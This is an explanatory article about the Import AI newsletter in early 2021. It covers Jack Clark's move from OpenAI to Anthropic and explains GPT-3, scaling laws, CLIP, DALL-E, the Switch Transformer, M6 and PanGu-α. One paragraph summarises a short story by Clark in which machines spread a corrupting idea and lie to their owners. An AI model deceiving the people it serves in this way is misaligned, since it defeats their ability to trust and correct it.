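# Import AI, January to June 2021: CLIP, DALL-E, Wu Dao and the founding of Anthropic

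## Import AI and its author's departure from OpenAI

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, began it in August 2016 and wrote issues 230 to about 255 in the first half of 2021. During those months he left OpenAI, the San Francisco company that had built the language model GPT-3, and founded Anthropic with a group of former colleagues. They announced the company in late May. In the same period, OpenAI published two models that link text with images, Google trained a neural network with more than a trillion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), and groups in China and elsewhere built their own versions of GPT-3. Clark wrote about these systems as they came out.

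Clark had reported on distributed systems, software that runs across many machines, for the technology news site The Register, and then on neural networks for Bloomberg. He likes to say that nobody else in the world had either beat. The first issue of *Import AI* (Clark, 2016) was a page of links with a sentence or two on each. In it, Clark joked that the greatest achievement of the past year at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to control superintelligent machines, was inventing the term "Vingean Reflection". Three weeks later, in issue 4, he told readers that he was joining OpenAI as Strategy and Communications Director and would keep up the newsletter in his spare time. He still had that title in April 2018, according to a biography in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018). By June 2019, when he submitted the *Written Testimony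 of Jack Clark* (2019) to the House science committee, he was OpenAI's Policy Director and sat on the steering committee of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly compilation of data on AI. He co-chaired the 2021 edition.

The readership at that point is known only roughly. Two profiles, OECD's *Jack Clark*, from his time at OpenAI, and CNAS's *Jack Clark*, from after he left, both mention "more than ten thousand experts". People usually supply such text themselves, so the count and the word "experts" are probably Clark's own. The two hosts give some idea of the circles he moved in. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, was working out how to classify AI systems for policymakers, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a defence think tank in Washington. The audience later grew to more than 25,000, according to an OECD profile from 2022, and eventually to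 70,000, according to Import AI's *About* page.

### Issue 230

*Import AI 230*, published on 4 January 2021, is fairly typical of the newsletter at the time. Clark opened with a batch of AI legislation that Congress had just passed by overriding a presidential veto of the annual defence bill. The next items were dancing robots from Boston Dynamics, a personal announcement, a chip company's new funding, a language test called SuperGLUE that had become too easy for models, and a collection of malware for training security software. Most of the longer items have, in order, a headline, a half-joking line between ellipses, a summary of the paper or announcement, a paragraph labelled "Why this matters", and a link to the original.

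Clark gives his own judgement mostly in those "Why this matters" paragraphs, which vary a good deal in substance. In the one on the defence bill, he only approves and complains that AI measures have to pass Congress as part of something bigger. In the one on Graphcore, a British chip designer that had raised $222 million, he makes an argument. Start-ups that try to displace Intel or NVIDIA nearly always fail, Clark wrote, and he named two that had. NVIDIA's graphics processors already did thousands of small calculations in parallel, and the company had won the AI market by investing in software that applied them to the matrix multiplications neural networks need. But AI had since become a large market and was still inefficient, which left an opening for a chip designed only for AI. Clark thought that someone would eventually succeed and wished Graphcore luck. Graphcore never took much of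 NVIDIA's business, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2024.

The malware item has a paragraph on "release ethics" instead. The security firms Sophos and ReversingLabs had published 20 million Windows program files, half of them malware that the firms had first disarmed. Clark reported their reasoning that the samples had been circulating for some time and that the data would help defenders more than attackers. Whether and how to publish something that others could misuse had been under discussion at OpenAI since 2019, when the company held back the full version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor.

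Each issue closes with a short science fiction story by Clark. In this one, "Hall of Mirrors", a person recalls from 2032 how someone fed a corrupting idea to one machine, which passed it to others, until the machines were lying to their owners. After voting schemes and technical repairs fail, people hand the machines over to children, whose endless "why" and "that's silly" work as a training signal and remove the idea. Clark lists his inspirations under every story, and the first one here was "learning from human feedback", a training method that OpenAI's safety researchers had been developing for several years.

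### Matthew van der Merwe's section

Matthew van der Merwe, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a few paragraphs on policy that ran between the research items and the story, with a standing note that Clark "(lightly)" edited them. Much of the newsletter's coverage of AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI reliable and under control, appeared in this section. In *Import AI 230*, van der Merwe recommended an annual review of research on existential risk and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend) by Larks, a pseudonymous contributor to the Alignment Forum. Larks had written the review for five years running, summarising each organisation's output partly to help people decide where to donate. In *Import AI 234*, in early February, van der Merwe recommended Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's bibliography of research on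 the safety of transformative AI. He noted a new safety podcast in *Import AI 238* and recommended an interview with Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, in *Import AI 240*.

These are pointers, a few sentences of praise and a link, and a reader would not have learned much alignment theory from them. One exception is a summary in *Import AI 241* of a primer by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. It at least sets out the parts of the problem: robustness (whether a system performs reliably in conditions that were absent from its training), assurance (whether people can understand why it behaves as it does) and specification (whether they can state its goals so that it behaves as they want).

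Van der Merwe argued more when he wrote about policy. In issue 234 he backed a proposal for the United States and its rivals to share more information about military AI and to limit its use in nuclear weapons systems, since no country gains from an accidental war. He was less enthusiastic about a paper that urged researchers on near-term and long-term harms to cooperate without first settling their theoretical differences. He noted that he had summarised a similar paper every February, in issues 133 and 183, and said he was not sure how many more the field needed. Issue 133 shows that he was contributing by about February 2019.

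His other item in issue 230 was about the newsletter itself. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving, had granted $14 million for research on AI risk in 2020 and $132 million since 2015. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser explained how the foundation chose what to fund in AI governance. He also listed work that he suspected had raised the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The list includes Import AI for its "well-informed coverage", along with CSET's newsletter, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter and a chapter by Clark on how to manage competition in AI without catastrophic accidents.

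Van der Merwe called the mention "a source of pride". He left out Muehlhauser's footnote, in which Muehlhauser wrote that each item presumably helped "by only a very small amount" and that in most cases it was not certain whether the item helped or harmed. The listing is good evidence that a major funder of AI safety read Import AI and thought well of it. Muehlhauser was openly guessing about the newsletter's effect on anything else.

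Van der Merwe's section appeared in *Import AI 241*, on 22 March 2021, but not in issue 247, on 3 May, or issue 248. Clark then covered some of the same topics himself. In *Import AI 248* he summarised a paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher at the University of Louisville, on people who doubt that superintelligent AI would be dangerous. Clark added that many of those who do worry about superintelligence have money and influence and are the least exposed to the failures of present-day systems, though he still thought the subject worth discussing.

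### Who left OpenAI

In a short personal announcement in issue 230, Clark wrote that he had left OpenAI "to work on something new with some colleagues" and that it would be a while before he had much to say about it. In the meantime, he would continue his policy work and his research on measuring AI. He said Import AI had "always been a personal project" and would continue. A few weeks later, issue 234 included an item on OpenAI's computing infrastructure, and he added an asterisk to the company's name with a note that he used to work there.

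In an organizational update on 29 December, six days before issue 230, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the direction of research with Ilya Sutskever. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", whom the company did not name, were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research".

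The tone is warm on both sides, and neither OpenAI nor Clark gave a reason for the split. The rest of the update hints at a possible reason. OpenAI had released its first commercial product that year, paid access to GPT-3 for outside developers, and was now putting research, product and partnerships under one executive, Mira Murati. She described the company's approach as learning about safety by deploying models in products, while the people leaving expected to do less product work.

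The other names came out gradually. *January 2021 News* (2021), a widely read monthly digest by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, listed Amodei, Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Tom Henighan, Chris Olah, Ben Mann and Paul Christiano, and reported that most of them were leaving for "an unspecified new entity". Contributors to an online forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, added Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell, whose LinkedIn profiles put their departures in December, January and February. Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's alignment research, instead set up a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

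One person in the thread took the loss of Amodei, Olah and Clark as a reason to think worse of OpenAI's effect on AI risk, and another wondered what alignment research the company had left. A third replied that Jan Leike had just joined to lead its alignment team. (Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024.)

### GPT-3, transformers and scaling laws

In early 2021, Clark and his readers compared nearly everything else to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced in May 2020. Given a stretch of text, GPT-3 assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. OpenAI trained it on about 570 gigabytes of text. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2's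 1.5 billion.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, roughly six per parameter per token. For 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, the total is 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

GPT-3's size mattered because it let the model do some tasks without further training. Clark explained in issue 238 that models were usually trained in two stages. Pretraining on a large, varied dataset gave a model broad abilities, and fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples then adapted it to one task. GPT-3 could often skip the second stage. If a user typed a few English sentences with their French translations, then another English sentence, the model would produce a French one. Researchers call this few-shot learning, though the model's parameters do not change, because the examples are only part of the text that the model continues.

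GPT-3 is a transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Before that, most language systems were LSTMs, which read a sentence one token at a time and compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. In *Import AI 219*, Clark wrote that people had switched to transformers because their built-in "attention" handles links between distant parts of the data well.

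Attention works as follows. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and from it computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of each token up to that point, which yields one score per token. It then rescales the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the value vectors under those weights. In matrix form, where d is the length of a key vector:

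Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In his first issue, Clark had quoted a sentence of a type that computers could not handle in 2016: "Joan made sure to thank Susan for all the help she had given." In a well-trained transformer, the vector for "she" can incorporate much of the vector for "Susan", no matter how many words separate them. GPT-3 has 96 layers of this kind, with further processing of each token in between. A transformer also handles all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to go through them in order. Transformers therefore make much better use of chips that calculate in parallel, which made very large models practical.

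Whether very large models were worth the money was a separate matter, and here readers in early 2021 had the scaling laws to go by. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for which they had trained many transformers of different sizes. They measured each model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute. For the number of parameters N, with ample data, they found

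L(N) ≈ (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a drop of 16 per cent, and the next factor of ten brings the same proportional drop again. A laboratory could therefore train small models, extend the line, and estimate how well a large one would predict text before paying for it. The law is silent on which abilities a given drop in loss will bring. Nor did its advice on how to divide a budget hold up: in 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, found that models like GPT-3 were too large for the amount of text they had trained on. The general claim, that more compute buys a predictable improvement, survived.

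Several of the people who left OpenAI had done this work. McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote the scaling paper. Brown was also the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Clark was one of its many co-authors.

Clark was mainly interested in how the scaling laws affected spending. In *Import AI 236* (February 2021), he reported that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at NVIDIA, had said that within five years a company might spend a billion dollars training a single language model. Clark commented that predictable performance had made it "easier and less risky for people to bet big" on such models. He expected trouble for universities and governments, which spread their science budgets over many small projects and could not easily concentrate that much money on one.

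In the same issue van der Merwe summarised *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, which reports on an October 2020 discussion of GPT-3 among researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere. He did not mention that Clark was one of the paper's four authors. The participants expected models to keep improving as they grew larger. They thought that others would widely reproduce models like GPT-3 within six to nine months, and that OpenAI and the other leading developers should use that time to set norms for responsible deployment. They also expected large models to work with several kinds of data at once, not just text, and OpenAI had already published two that did by the time van der Merwe's summary appeared.

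## CLIP, DALL-E and a trillion-parameter model, January and February 2021

OpenAI announced two image models, CLIP and DALL-E, on 5 January 2021, the day after Clark told his readers that he had left the company. CLIP scores how well a piece of text fits an image, and DALL-E draws an image from a caption. Clark co-wrote the CLIP paper with eleven others, but he barely mentioned either model in his newsletter that winter. In January he wrote instead about Google's Switch Transformer, which has more than a trillion parameters but uses only a tiny share of them on any one word.

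### CLIP

Most image classifiers in 2020 learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories, such as the 1,000 in the standard ImageNet test, and could only choose from that list. Adding a category required collecting and labeling more photographs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead used the text that already accompanies images on the web. They collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching for half a million words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per search so that common subjects would not dominate the data.

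Their first design tried to predict each image's caption word for word, which is hard because people write many different things alongside similar pictures. A simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order, learned ImageNet's categories three times faster. CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, matches whole captions to images instead of predicting words, which was another four times faster.

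CLIP consists of two networks that train together. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and the other, a small transformer, turns text into a vector with the same number of entries. The program scales every vector to length one, so multiplying an image vector and a text vector entry by entry and adding up the products gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

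Take a batch of four pairs. Comparing every image with every text gives sixteen similarities, which partway through training might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| | "our dog at the beach" | "red bicycle for sale" | "tomato soup" | "lighthouse at dusk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | **0.30** | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.14 | **0.28** | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.09 | 0.10 | **0.31** | 0.07 |
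| Photo of the lighthouse | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | **0.27** |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Training should raise those four numbers and lower the other twelve. If s_ij is the similarity of image i and text j, the program computes the probability that text j belongs to image i as

p(text j | image i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

where τ, the "temperature", is one more number that training adjusts, starting from 0.07. For the dog photo, dividing the top row by 0.07 and taking exponentials gives about 72.7, 5.6, 4.2 and 13.1. The right caption therefore gets 72.7 / 95.5, or 76 per cent, and the loss for that row is −ln 0.76, about 0.27. A blind guess among four would score −ln 0.25, or 1.39.

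The program then does the same calculation down each column, this time for the probability that each image belongs to a given text. In the first column the dog photo gets only 72 per cent, because the lighthouse photo, with some sand in it, also fits "our dog at the beach" fairly well. The loss for the batch is the average over the rows and columns, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce it. The real batches had 32,768 pairs, so the full table had more than a billion entries. With that many wrong captions to rule out, the encoders have to pick up breeds, places and styles as well as tell dogs from bicycles.

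This procedure uses no list of categories, but a user can supply one afterwards. For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues put each category name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." and ran the 1,000 sentences through the text encoder. To classify a photograph, CLIP computes its image vector and picks the sentence whose vector is most similar. The wording affects accuracy. "Boxer" might be a dog or an athlete, so for a dataset of pets it helps to add that the photo shows a type of pet. The sentence template and averaging over 80 phrasings together raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost five percentage points.

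The best CLIP model got 76.2 per cent of ImageNet right in this way, without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled images. That equals ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 trained on all of them. The best earlier attempt to learn from web text in this zero-shot way had reached 11.5 per cent. Conventional training was still well ahead at 88.4 per cent, but conventional models lost more accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. A ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet score as CLIP fell to 25 per cent on sketches of the same categories, where CLIP got 60. On household objects photographed from odd angles, the ResNet got 33 per cent and CLIP got 72. This is probably the most important result in the paper, since it suggests that part of what the older models had learned was specific to ImageNet's photographs.

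Zero-shot CLIP beat a classifier fitted to ResNet-50's features on 16 of 27 datasets. It won by 29 points on car models and lost by 37 on satellite images. It was also poor at counting objects, spotting tumours in tissue samples and judging the distance to the nearest car. It got 88 per cent on handwritten digits, worse than a very simple statistical model working from the raw pixels, presumably because few web images look like the ones in that test. Radford and colleagues estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about a thousand times more compute to match the best specialised systems overall.

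In March, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the first AI link in Gwern Branwen's *March 2021 News* (2021), described another weakness in CLIP. When OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned to read because words in a picture often recur in its caption, and it gave the word on the note more weight than the fruit.

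CLIP lets users write their own categories, so the researchers tested it for bias in the CLIP paper. They gave it portraits from FairFace, a dataset with a balanced mix of races, and added labels such as "criminal", "thief", "gorilla" and "chimpanzee" to the ordinary ones. CLIP assigned 4.9 per cent of the faces to a non-human category. The rate was about 14 per cent for Black people and below 8 per cent for every other group. CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5 per cent of the men and 9.8 per cent of the women. Young people also received the offensive labels unusually often, but the rate dropped sharply when the researchers added the label "child". The results therefore depend partly on the training data and partly on the list of labels, which anyone using CLIP could write in a minute. The tests also showed that CLIP could pick the right celebrity out of 100 names 59 per cent of the time,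 although nobody had trained it to recognise faces.

### DALL-E

DALL-E applies GPT-3's method to pictures. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer to predict the next token, with some tokens representing pieces of an image. They did not use pixels as tokens because a 256 by 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers, far too many for a transformer of that time, and most of them encode fine texture that matters little for what the picture shows.

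They therefore first trained a separate network, a discrete variational autoencoder. Its encoder reduces the image to a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the grid. The 1,024 tokens make the sequence 192 times shorter. The rebuilt images are recognisable but lose some detail, such as the texture of a cat's fur or the writing on a shopfront.

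The transformer then learns from sequences made up of a caption of up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens. It has 12 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it on 250 million image-text pairs from the internet. They gave errors on image tokens seven times the weight of errors on text tokens because they mainly cared about the pictures. To generate an image, DALL-E samples the image tokens one at a time, each based on the caption and the image tokens before it, and passes the finished grid to the decoder.

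DALL-E's samples vary a lot in quality. For each caption, Ramesh and colleagues generated 512 images, had CLIP score them against the caption and kept the best. This produced, "with varying degrees of reliability", a tapir made of accordion, a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, and neon signs with legible words.

In the human evaluation, five people compared each DALL-E image with one from DF-GAN, an earlier system. The captions came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs on which DF-GAN had trained. The majority found DALL-E's image more realistic 90.0 per cent of the time and a better match for the caption 93.3 per cent of the time. CLIP had picked each DALL-E image from 512, so these figures describe the two models working together. On a specialised dataset of birds, DALL-E did much worse than earlier systems by the usual automatic measure of image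 quality.

OpenAI released CLIP's code and, in stages, its trained models, but it released only the image compressor from DALL-E. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023) traces the token method through CogView, a Chinese-language counterpart, to Google's Parti and Muse. OpenAI switched to another technique for DALL-E 2 in 2022, then went back to predicting images piece by piece in 2025, when GPT-4o's built-in image generator replaced DALL-E in ChatGPT. CLIP-style training lasted longer, as a common way to make the image encoders that language models use to process images.

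### What Clark wrote about them

Other people who followed AI noticed the two models immediately. *January 2021 News* listed DALL-E first among its AI links. On 11 February, a panel that included Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, spent most of an online discussion on CLIP and DALL-E, according to the notes in *Recent Breakthroughs in AI (Karpathy, Johnson et al, Feb 2021)*.

Issue 230 of Import AI came out a day too early to cover CLIP and DALL-E. Of issues 231 to 237, only 234 mentions either one. In an item on a German law that lets child abuse investigators create synthetic images, Clark listed things generative models could now make and gave DALL-E, in brackets, as the example for "stylized cartoons".

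CLIP first appears in issue 238, on 1 March, again in brackets, as an example of a model trained on both text and images. A week later, in *Import AI 239*, Clark (2021) compared the Chinese model M6 with it. In issue 240, on 14 March, he covered a use of CLIP for the first time. Someone on Twitter had combined it with an image generator to make ponies that looked like Elvis, Beyoncé and Justin Bieber, and Clark took this as a sign that "endless, generative and recombinative media" would reshape the century. Issue 241 mentions neither model.

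Clark did not say in any of these mentions that he had co-written the CLIP paper. The item directly after the ponies was about the AI Index, and there he did say that he had co-chaired the Index. He did not explain why he passed over the two announcements.

Despite this gap in his coverage, Clark (2021) was interested in AI-generated media. In *Import AI 233* he recommended a website with a million AI-generated anime characters, and in *Import AI 237* he introduced six hours of synthetic drum loops with the prediction that AI was "about to create a world of infinite-x", which would eventually include movies. DALL-E was better evidence for that prediction than either. The gap also shows in his item on SEER, a Facebook vision model that learned from a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures. Clark was impressed that SEER reached 77.9 per cent on ImageNet after seeing a tenth of the labelled images,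 though he pointed out that this was still tens of thousands of examples. CLIP had come within two percentage points of that score without training on any of ImageNet's labelled images.

### The Switch Transformer

Clark named Google's new language model first in the title of issue 232. The paper on it, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021), described a way to give a network many more parameters without making it slower to run.

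In an ordinary transformer layer, the attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a small "feed-forward" network processes each token separately. Every token goes through the same feed-forward network. The Switch Transformer has many of these side by side, its "experts", and sends each token to just one. For a token with vector x, a router multiplies x by a vector w_i for each expert i and turns the results into probabilities:

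p_i(x) = exp(w_i · x) / Σ_j exp(w_j · x)

The router sends each token to the expert with the highest probability, and the layer outputs that expert's result multiplied by p_i(x). This multiplication lets the router learn. Training cannot gradually adjust the choice of expert, which is all-or-nothing, but p_i(x) changes smoothly with w_i, so training can raise it for experts that help and lower it for those that do not. Earlier designs sent each token to at least two experts because researchers thought the router needed a comparison to learn from. Fedus and Zoph found one was enough, which halves the expert computation and simplifies the traffic between chips.

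Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then get more training and receive even more tokens. An extra term in the loss counteracts this because it is lowest when all experts receive equal shares of the tokens. Each expert also has a fixed capacity, and tokens beyond that limit skip the expert and continue to the next layer.

With the same hardware, the Switch models reached a given quality up to seven times faster than T5, Google's comparable dense model, in which every token uses every parameter of the layers it passes through. The largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3, and nearly all of them sit in the experts. It has 30 layers with 2,048 experts each, and one expert is a pair of 2,080 × 6,144 matrices, or about 26 million parameters:

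30 × 2,048 × 25.6 million ≈ 1.57 trillion

Each token in the trillion-parameter model uses only one expert per layer. Including attention parameters, that is between one and two billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, so the model does far less arithmetic per token. Total parameter count can also be a poor guide to performance. Fedus and Zoph's 395-billion-parameter version, which does several times more computation per token than their 1.6-trillion-parameter version, beat it by 89.6 to 87.7 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

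In *Import AI 232*, Clark explained that the method adds parameters while keeping compute constant. But he left out the routing and described the new models as "far in excess of GPT-3", so a reader could easily have concluded that Google had built something nine times as powerful. Such designs, called mixture of experts, have since become normal for the largest models, and developers now usually give both the total number of parameters and the number used per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token.

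In his closing paragraph, Clark wrote that such work was in a way "an intrinsically political act", odd as that might sound, because a tiny set of people with a lot of capital were training systems on slices of the internet and then deploying them widely. He did not develop the point, but the Switch Transformer illustrates it. Google later released the trained models, but running the largest one requires holding all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory, including those that are idle. At two bytes each, they fill 3.2 terabytes, or about 200 of the 16-gigabyte chips on which OpenAI trained DALL-E, so a university department could download the model for free and still be unable to run it.

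### Forecasts for 2026

The deadlines for two sets of forecasts from these weeks have now passed. In one, Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA thought a billion-dollar training run was possible within five years, by February 2026. In the passage Clark quoted, he reasoned that spending a billion dollars on compute to train a single model "could make sense" if the model could bring in several billion.

Companies seldom publish the cost of a training run, so most figures are estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost about half a billion dollars to train. Clark roughly calculated in *Import AI 367*, in 2024, that 10²⁶ operations cost around $70 million. At that rate, a billion dollars would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 4,000 times what GPT-3 needed. Someone may have spent a billion dollars on one run by the deadline,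 but the estimate for Grok 4 is only half that.

Catanzaro's prediction was more accurate about the amount of money than about its use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than on the final training of released models. A university could no more afford that than a single billion-dollar training run, so Clark's worry about academia and governments still holds.

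The other forecasts come from Metaculus, a site where people compete to make accurate predictions. In *Import AI 231*, van der Merwe listed the median answers from the site's AI tournament. Participants expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to be worth $2.6 trillion in December 2026, twice its value when they made the forecast. Alphabet passed that mark in 2025 and was worth $4 trillion by January 2026, so even people who had chosen to forecast AI progress greatly underestimated its effect on Google's share price.

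They did better on supercomputers. Their median forecast for the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest in 2026, as measured by the twice-yearly Top500 list, was about 20 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). The total rose from 2.4 in November 2020 to 13.8 in June 2025, and at the same average growth rate it would reach about 20 in June 2026 and 24 in November. But the list has become a poor guide to AI, because it includes only machines whose owners run a standard test and submit the result, and AI companies mostly haven't done so for their largest clusters.

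## Chinese models, copies of GPT-3 and harder tests, March to May 2021

Through February 2021, the largest models Clark covered came from OpenAI and Google. In the spring he wrote about two from China and the first results of a volunteer effort to copy GPT-3 and give it away. He also worried that researchers were running out of tests hard enough to compare such models, because he thought governments could not make sensible AI policy without good measurements.

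### M6

Clark opened *Import AI 239*, on 8 March, with M6, a model that the online retailer Alibaba and Tsinghua University built for Chinese text and images. They trained it on about 60 million images and 292 gigabytes of text, and Clark compared the image-text pairs in that data with those used to train CLIP.

Unlike CLIP, which only scores how well a text fits an image, M6 writes text. In *M6*, Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches, used a ResNet-50 to turn each patch into a vector, and put these vectors in a sequence with the word vectors so that a single transformer could process both. Most earlier systems ran an object detector over the image first, which suited Alibaba's product photos poorly because over 90 per cent of those in a sample of a million contained fewer than five objects.

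Lin and colleagues trained M6 on four tasks. In two, it had to fill in hidden passages or continue a text. In the other two, it was also given an image and had to write a caption or fill in the hidden parts of an existing one. After training, M6 could answer questions about pictures, describe products and write classical poems. To generate images, they used DALL-E's two-stage method and fine-tuned M6 on 1.8 million images from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. One set of samples shows high heels in military camouflage. M6 was therefore at least as similar to DALL-E as to CLIP, but Clark did not mention DALL-E.

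People judged the models' answers to 200 questions about pictures. A plain transformer got 66.8 per cent right, a 327-million-parameter M6 got 71.0 and the 10-billion-parameter version got 74.7. The largest model still got fewer than half of the questions about numbers right. Lin and colleagues built two of their other tests from Taobao listings, so outsiders could not easily compare M6 with CLIP or other models.

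M6 also had a 100-billion-parameter version, a mixture of experts that does far less arithmetic per token than its size suggests. It came close to the 10-billion-parameter version's loss in about half the time, but it doesn't appear in the tables of task results. Clark noticed this and treated M6 as a 10-billion-parameter model.

His headline said that China had trained it "using NVIDIA's code". The 10-billion-parameter model did not fit on one chip, so Lin and colleagues split it across several using the method NVIDIA had published for its own Megatron-LM. For the larger version they used Alibaba's in-house software but ran it on 128 NVIDIA A100s, so they depended on NVIDIA more for chips than for code.

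Clark expected many such models, "magnifying and minimizing different cultures" depending on who trained them. He wondered when India, Europe or Africa would produce one, and whether Tsinghua students or only Alibaba's researchers would get to use M6. He also noted that the paper didn't discuss bias, which he called typical of Chinese research organisations, and he asked readers for counterexamples. *Trends in China's LLMs*, a later survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that half of the Chinese projects it covered discussed ethics or governance, though Clark may have been right about the papers he had seen by March 2021.

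### PanGu-α

Eight weeks later, in *Import AI 247*, Clark reported that China had "finally" trained its own GPT-3. The model, PanGu-α, came from Huawei and its academic partners and had about 200 billion parameters. CPM, an earlier Chinese model in GPT-3's style, had only a few billion. Clark wrote that the world now had two public generative models "reflecting two different cultures".

That culture comes from the training text, which the developers filtered heavily. For *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) started with nearly 80 terabytes of text and kept 1.1. They removed web pages with less than 60 per cent Chinese characters, along with advertisements and duplicates, and used one classifier to catch spam and another to catch poor writing. They also dropped documents that contained more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" ones. About two thirds of what remained was web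 pages and a quarter was e-books. Lin and colleagues had likewise removed sentences with words related to "certain political issues" from M6's data. PanGu-α therefore reflects Chinese writing from which its developers had removed what they considered harmful or sensitive. Clark did not mention this filtering.

Calling these models "public" also overstated their availability. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release the model, and Zeng and colleagues were still looking for "a proper way" to give others access to theirs.

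Clark was also interested in the hardware. He used the word "chiplomacy" for the politics of who can make and buy advanced chips, and had written in *Import AI 231* that American attempts to hold back China's chip industry were "pouring jetfuel" on it. Huawei trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of its own Ascend 910 processors with its own software. Storing the model takes about 750 gigabytes, and a processor of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory, so Zeng and colleagues split the 64 layers into 16 groups of four and cut the matrices within each layer into 8 slices. They ran 16 copies of this arrangement on different parts of the data, which used all 2,048 processors (16 × 8 × 16). Halfway through training, they moved half of the processors to other experiments.

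### Equal size, unequal training

Clark called PanGu-α equivalent to GPT-3 in parameters but added that it had trained on "way fewer tokens". VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese language equivalent of GPT 3* put the number at 40 billion. It gave 499 billion for GPT-3, but that is the size of GPT-3's dataset, and the training run used about 300 billion. With training compute at roughly six operations per parameter per token, the two models compare as follows:

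| | PanGu-α | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 207 billion | 175 billion |
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 300 billion |
| Training compute (operations) | 5.0 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.19 | 1.7 |

PanGu-α was the larger model and had less than a sixth of the training. According to the PanGu-α team's *PanGu-α Introduction*, the whole corpus came to about 250 billion tokens, so most of the 1.1 terabytes played no part in training the big model. (The 40 billion is not quite certain. One column in the paper's breakdown of the data would imply more than 300 billion, but it contradicts the column beside it.)

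DeepMind's researchers later arrived at a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. For 5 × 10²² operations, the best model size under this rule is about 20 billion parameters, a tenth of PanGu-α's size.

The results show this effect. Zeng and colleagues also trained a version with 13 billion parameters, which had a perplexity of 17.69 on the same test text where the 207-billion version had 15.59. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 16 means the uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 16 equally likely ones.) The larger model's loss was about 4 per cent lower, whereas the 2020 scaling law would predict 19 per cent for a model 16 times as large with ample data. That law came from English text, so the comparison is rough, but Zeng and colleagues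 also called their models "under-trained", since the loss was still falling when they stopped.

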